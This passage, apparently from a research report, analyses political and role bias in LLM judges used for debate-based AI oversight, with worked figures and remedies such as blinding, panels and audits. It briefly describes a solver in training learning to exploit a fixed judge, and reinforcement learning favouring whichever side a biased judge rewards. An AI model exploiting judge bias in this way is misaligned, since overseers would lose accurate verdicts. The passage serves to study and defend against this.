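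LoFa is a limited test of judges. Its arguments contain invented facts as well as fallacies, so a model may change its answer because of the false evidence rather than the faulty reasoning. The benchmark also has no good arguments that should change a model's answer, so a model that ignored every argument would score 100% but be useless as a debate judge. The six models tested are also much older than current ones.

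### The PoliticsBench calibration

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) has models role-play political dilemmas and uses LLM judges to place their answers on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Khetan and Khetan first tested the judges (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) on three control texts. On average, the judges scored the left-leaning text 50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5.

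The judges clearly separated the three texts and ranked them correctly. The calibration also shows that a score of zero on this scale does not mean balanced, so a model that scores 15 on the benchmark may have no political lean.

Khetan and Khetan suggest that the judges strongly penalise right-leaning text. But the score of −62.3 is a position on a political scale, not a rating of quality. There was only one text per side, and the right-leaning one may have expressed stronger views than the left-leaning one.

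The scoring formula offers another explanation for the balanced text's score. The judges rate ten traits from 0 to 20, and the formula subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies by a weight and adds up the results. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a left-wing trait, with a weight of 0.875. "Moral certainty" counts as right-wing, with a weight of −1. Suppose a text that carefully weighs both sides gets 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 2 for moral certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else:

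score = 0.875 × (18 − 10) − 1 × (2 − 10) = 7 + 8 = 15

This score is almost the same as the balanced text's, though the judges in this example have no political preference. The actual ratings may have been different, but the result is not evidence that the judges lean to one side unless the formula can be ruled out as its cause.

The three judges also gave the balanced text very similar scores, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This agreement doesn't make 15.5 correct, because judges can share a slant, and these also shared a formula. A better calibration would use many texts per side that raters from both parties considered equally far from the centre. Even then, it would measure how judges recognise political values, not how evenly they judge reasoning.

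### How small differences add up

Suppose two sides in a debate make equally good arguments, none of them fallacious. A judge wrongly flags 10% of side A's arguments and 15% of side B's. The side with fewer flags wins, and each side wins half of the ties.

With one argument each, A wins outright if the judge flags only B's argument, which happens 13.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.15). B wins outright 8.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.85). The other 78% are ties, and A gets half of them, so A wins 52.5% of debates in total. Its advantage grows with the number of arguments:

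| Arguments per side | Debates won by side A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 86% |

The advantage grows with the number of arguments because the expected gap in flags increases faster than the effect of chance. With 20 arguments each, B gets one more flag than A on average, and chance typically moves the difference by about two. With 100 each, B gets five more on average, and chance typically moves the difference by about five.

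These figures assume that the judge's flags are independent, meaning that flagging one argument doesn't change the chance of flagging another. Real flags may cluster, for example if a side keeps using a scheme that the judge tends to flag. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either all of a side's arguments or none of them, A wins 52.5% of debates however many arguments there are. Most judges also weigh arguments instead of just counting flags.

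Small differences can also add up over the course of training. Even with one argument per side, A would win about 5,250 of 10,000 training debates. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more reward on average, so a model that could choose its side would learn to choose A, and running more debates would not cancel the judge's lean.

### Remedies

Blinding means hiding information that should not affect the verdict, such as a speaker's party or which model wrote an answer. It helps if the judge reacts to that information. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges with 12 kinds of irrelevant cue, none of them political. When they added a statement of the writer's race to the better of two answers, seven reward models reversed between 18% and 55% of the verdicts they had previously got right. Some of these reversals may have been a reaction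 to any irrelevant remark rather than to race specifically, since the experiment had no neutral remark for comparison. Blinding would remove the cue either way.

It would not help if the judge's errors came from the arguments themselves, and it made little difference to the judge's scores in *Poli-Bias*.

Swapping the order of two answers tests a judge for position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping changed 32% of verdicts by a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% by a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7. Judging every debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts is an easy way to cancel this bias. It doesn't remove political bias, because a judge that is harsher on one political side can be equally harsh on it in both orders.

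Swapping the political sides of an argument can show whether a model judge favors one side, but this is hard to do in real debates, where the two sides rely on different evidence.

A panel of judges from different developers would help if the judges made mistakes independently. Suppose nine judges each had the false-flag rates in the example above, and the panel flagged an argument only when at least five of them did. If their mistakes were independent, the panel would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of either side's arguments. If they always made the same mistakes, the rates would stay at 10% and 15%.

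Real panels seem closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On that dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Yang and colleagues similarly found that mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent. Models from the same family may be even more alike, since *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports that model family partly explains how strongly leading judges agree.

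Some evidence favours mixed panels. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with varied models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while single-model panels became slightly less accurate. The judges in the varied panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. A mixed panel may therefore correct a slant peculiar to one judge, but it offers little protection against a slant that most models share.

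The most direct remedy is to measure each judge's error rates for each political side, using arguments whose quality is already known. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this audit. For example, two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were equally accurate on ordinary answers (83%), but irrelevant cues reversed 23% of one model's correct verdicts and 11% of the other's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring errors for every combination of judge and judged model, because judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given.

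An audit should also use the same prompt as the real task, because worked examples in the prompt can make a judge's errors one-sided, as they did in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. An audit can go out of date during training. The judge Kenton and colleagues used never changed, but without a critic its verdicts became less accurate as the solver learned to exploit it. Developers would need to repeat the audit on the arguments the model in training currently produces.

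To fix a gap found by an audit, developers could allow for the expected number of false flags on each side. This conflicts with blinding, because it requires knowing which side an argument favours, and it works only while the error rates stay the same. Retraining the judge may be better. Zhou and colleagues reduced judges' reactions to irrelevant cues by training them on pairs in which the worse answer contained the cue. None of these studies tried this training for political slant.

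### Oversight questions that are not political

Much of the material LLM judges check is not political. A judge's preference for left-leaning statements is weak evidence of whether it will spot an error in a proof or a program. Researchers can also check the answers to such tasks directly, which makes uneven errors easier to find.

The causes of uneven judgment are more likely to carry over to AI oversight than the political lean is. Bertolazzi and colleagues found belief bias in syllogisms about dogs and cats, and Carro and colleagues found that assigned beliefs about technology affected judges' verdicts. In a technical debate, the sides may be a solver and a critic instead of two political parties. A judge can still favour one of these roles, as when the critic won almost every mathematics debate with long objections.

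A similar problem could affect decisions about AI safety. Suppose one model argues that a new system is safe to release and another argues that it isn't. If the judge rates "safe" as the more believable conclusion, it might wrongly label more of the second model's sound arguments as fallacies. None of the studies described here tests this. Researchers could test it with invented test reports that give equally strong evidence for both conclusions, then compare the judge's false-positive rates for arguments on each side.

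The political findings apply most directly where oversight involves disputed values, such as judging advice on public policy or deciding what counts as harmful speech. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because these tasks have no answer key. Developers therefore can't use the task itself to check whether a judge makes more errors against one side, and have to audit the judge on matched arguments instead.
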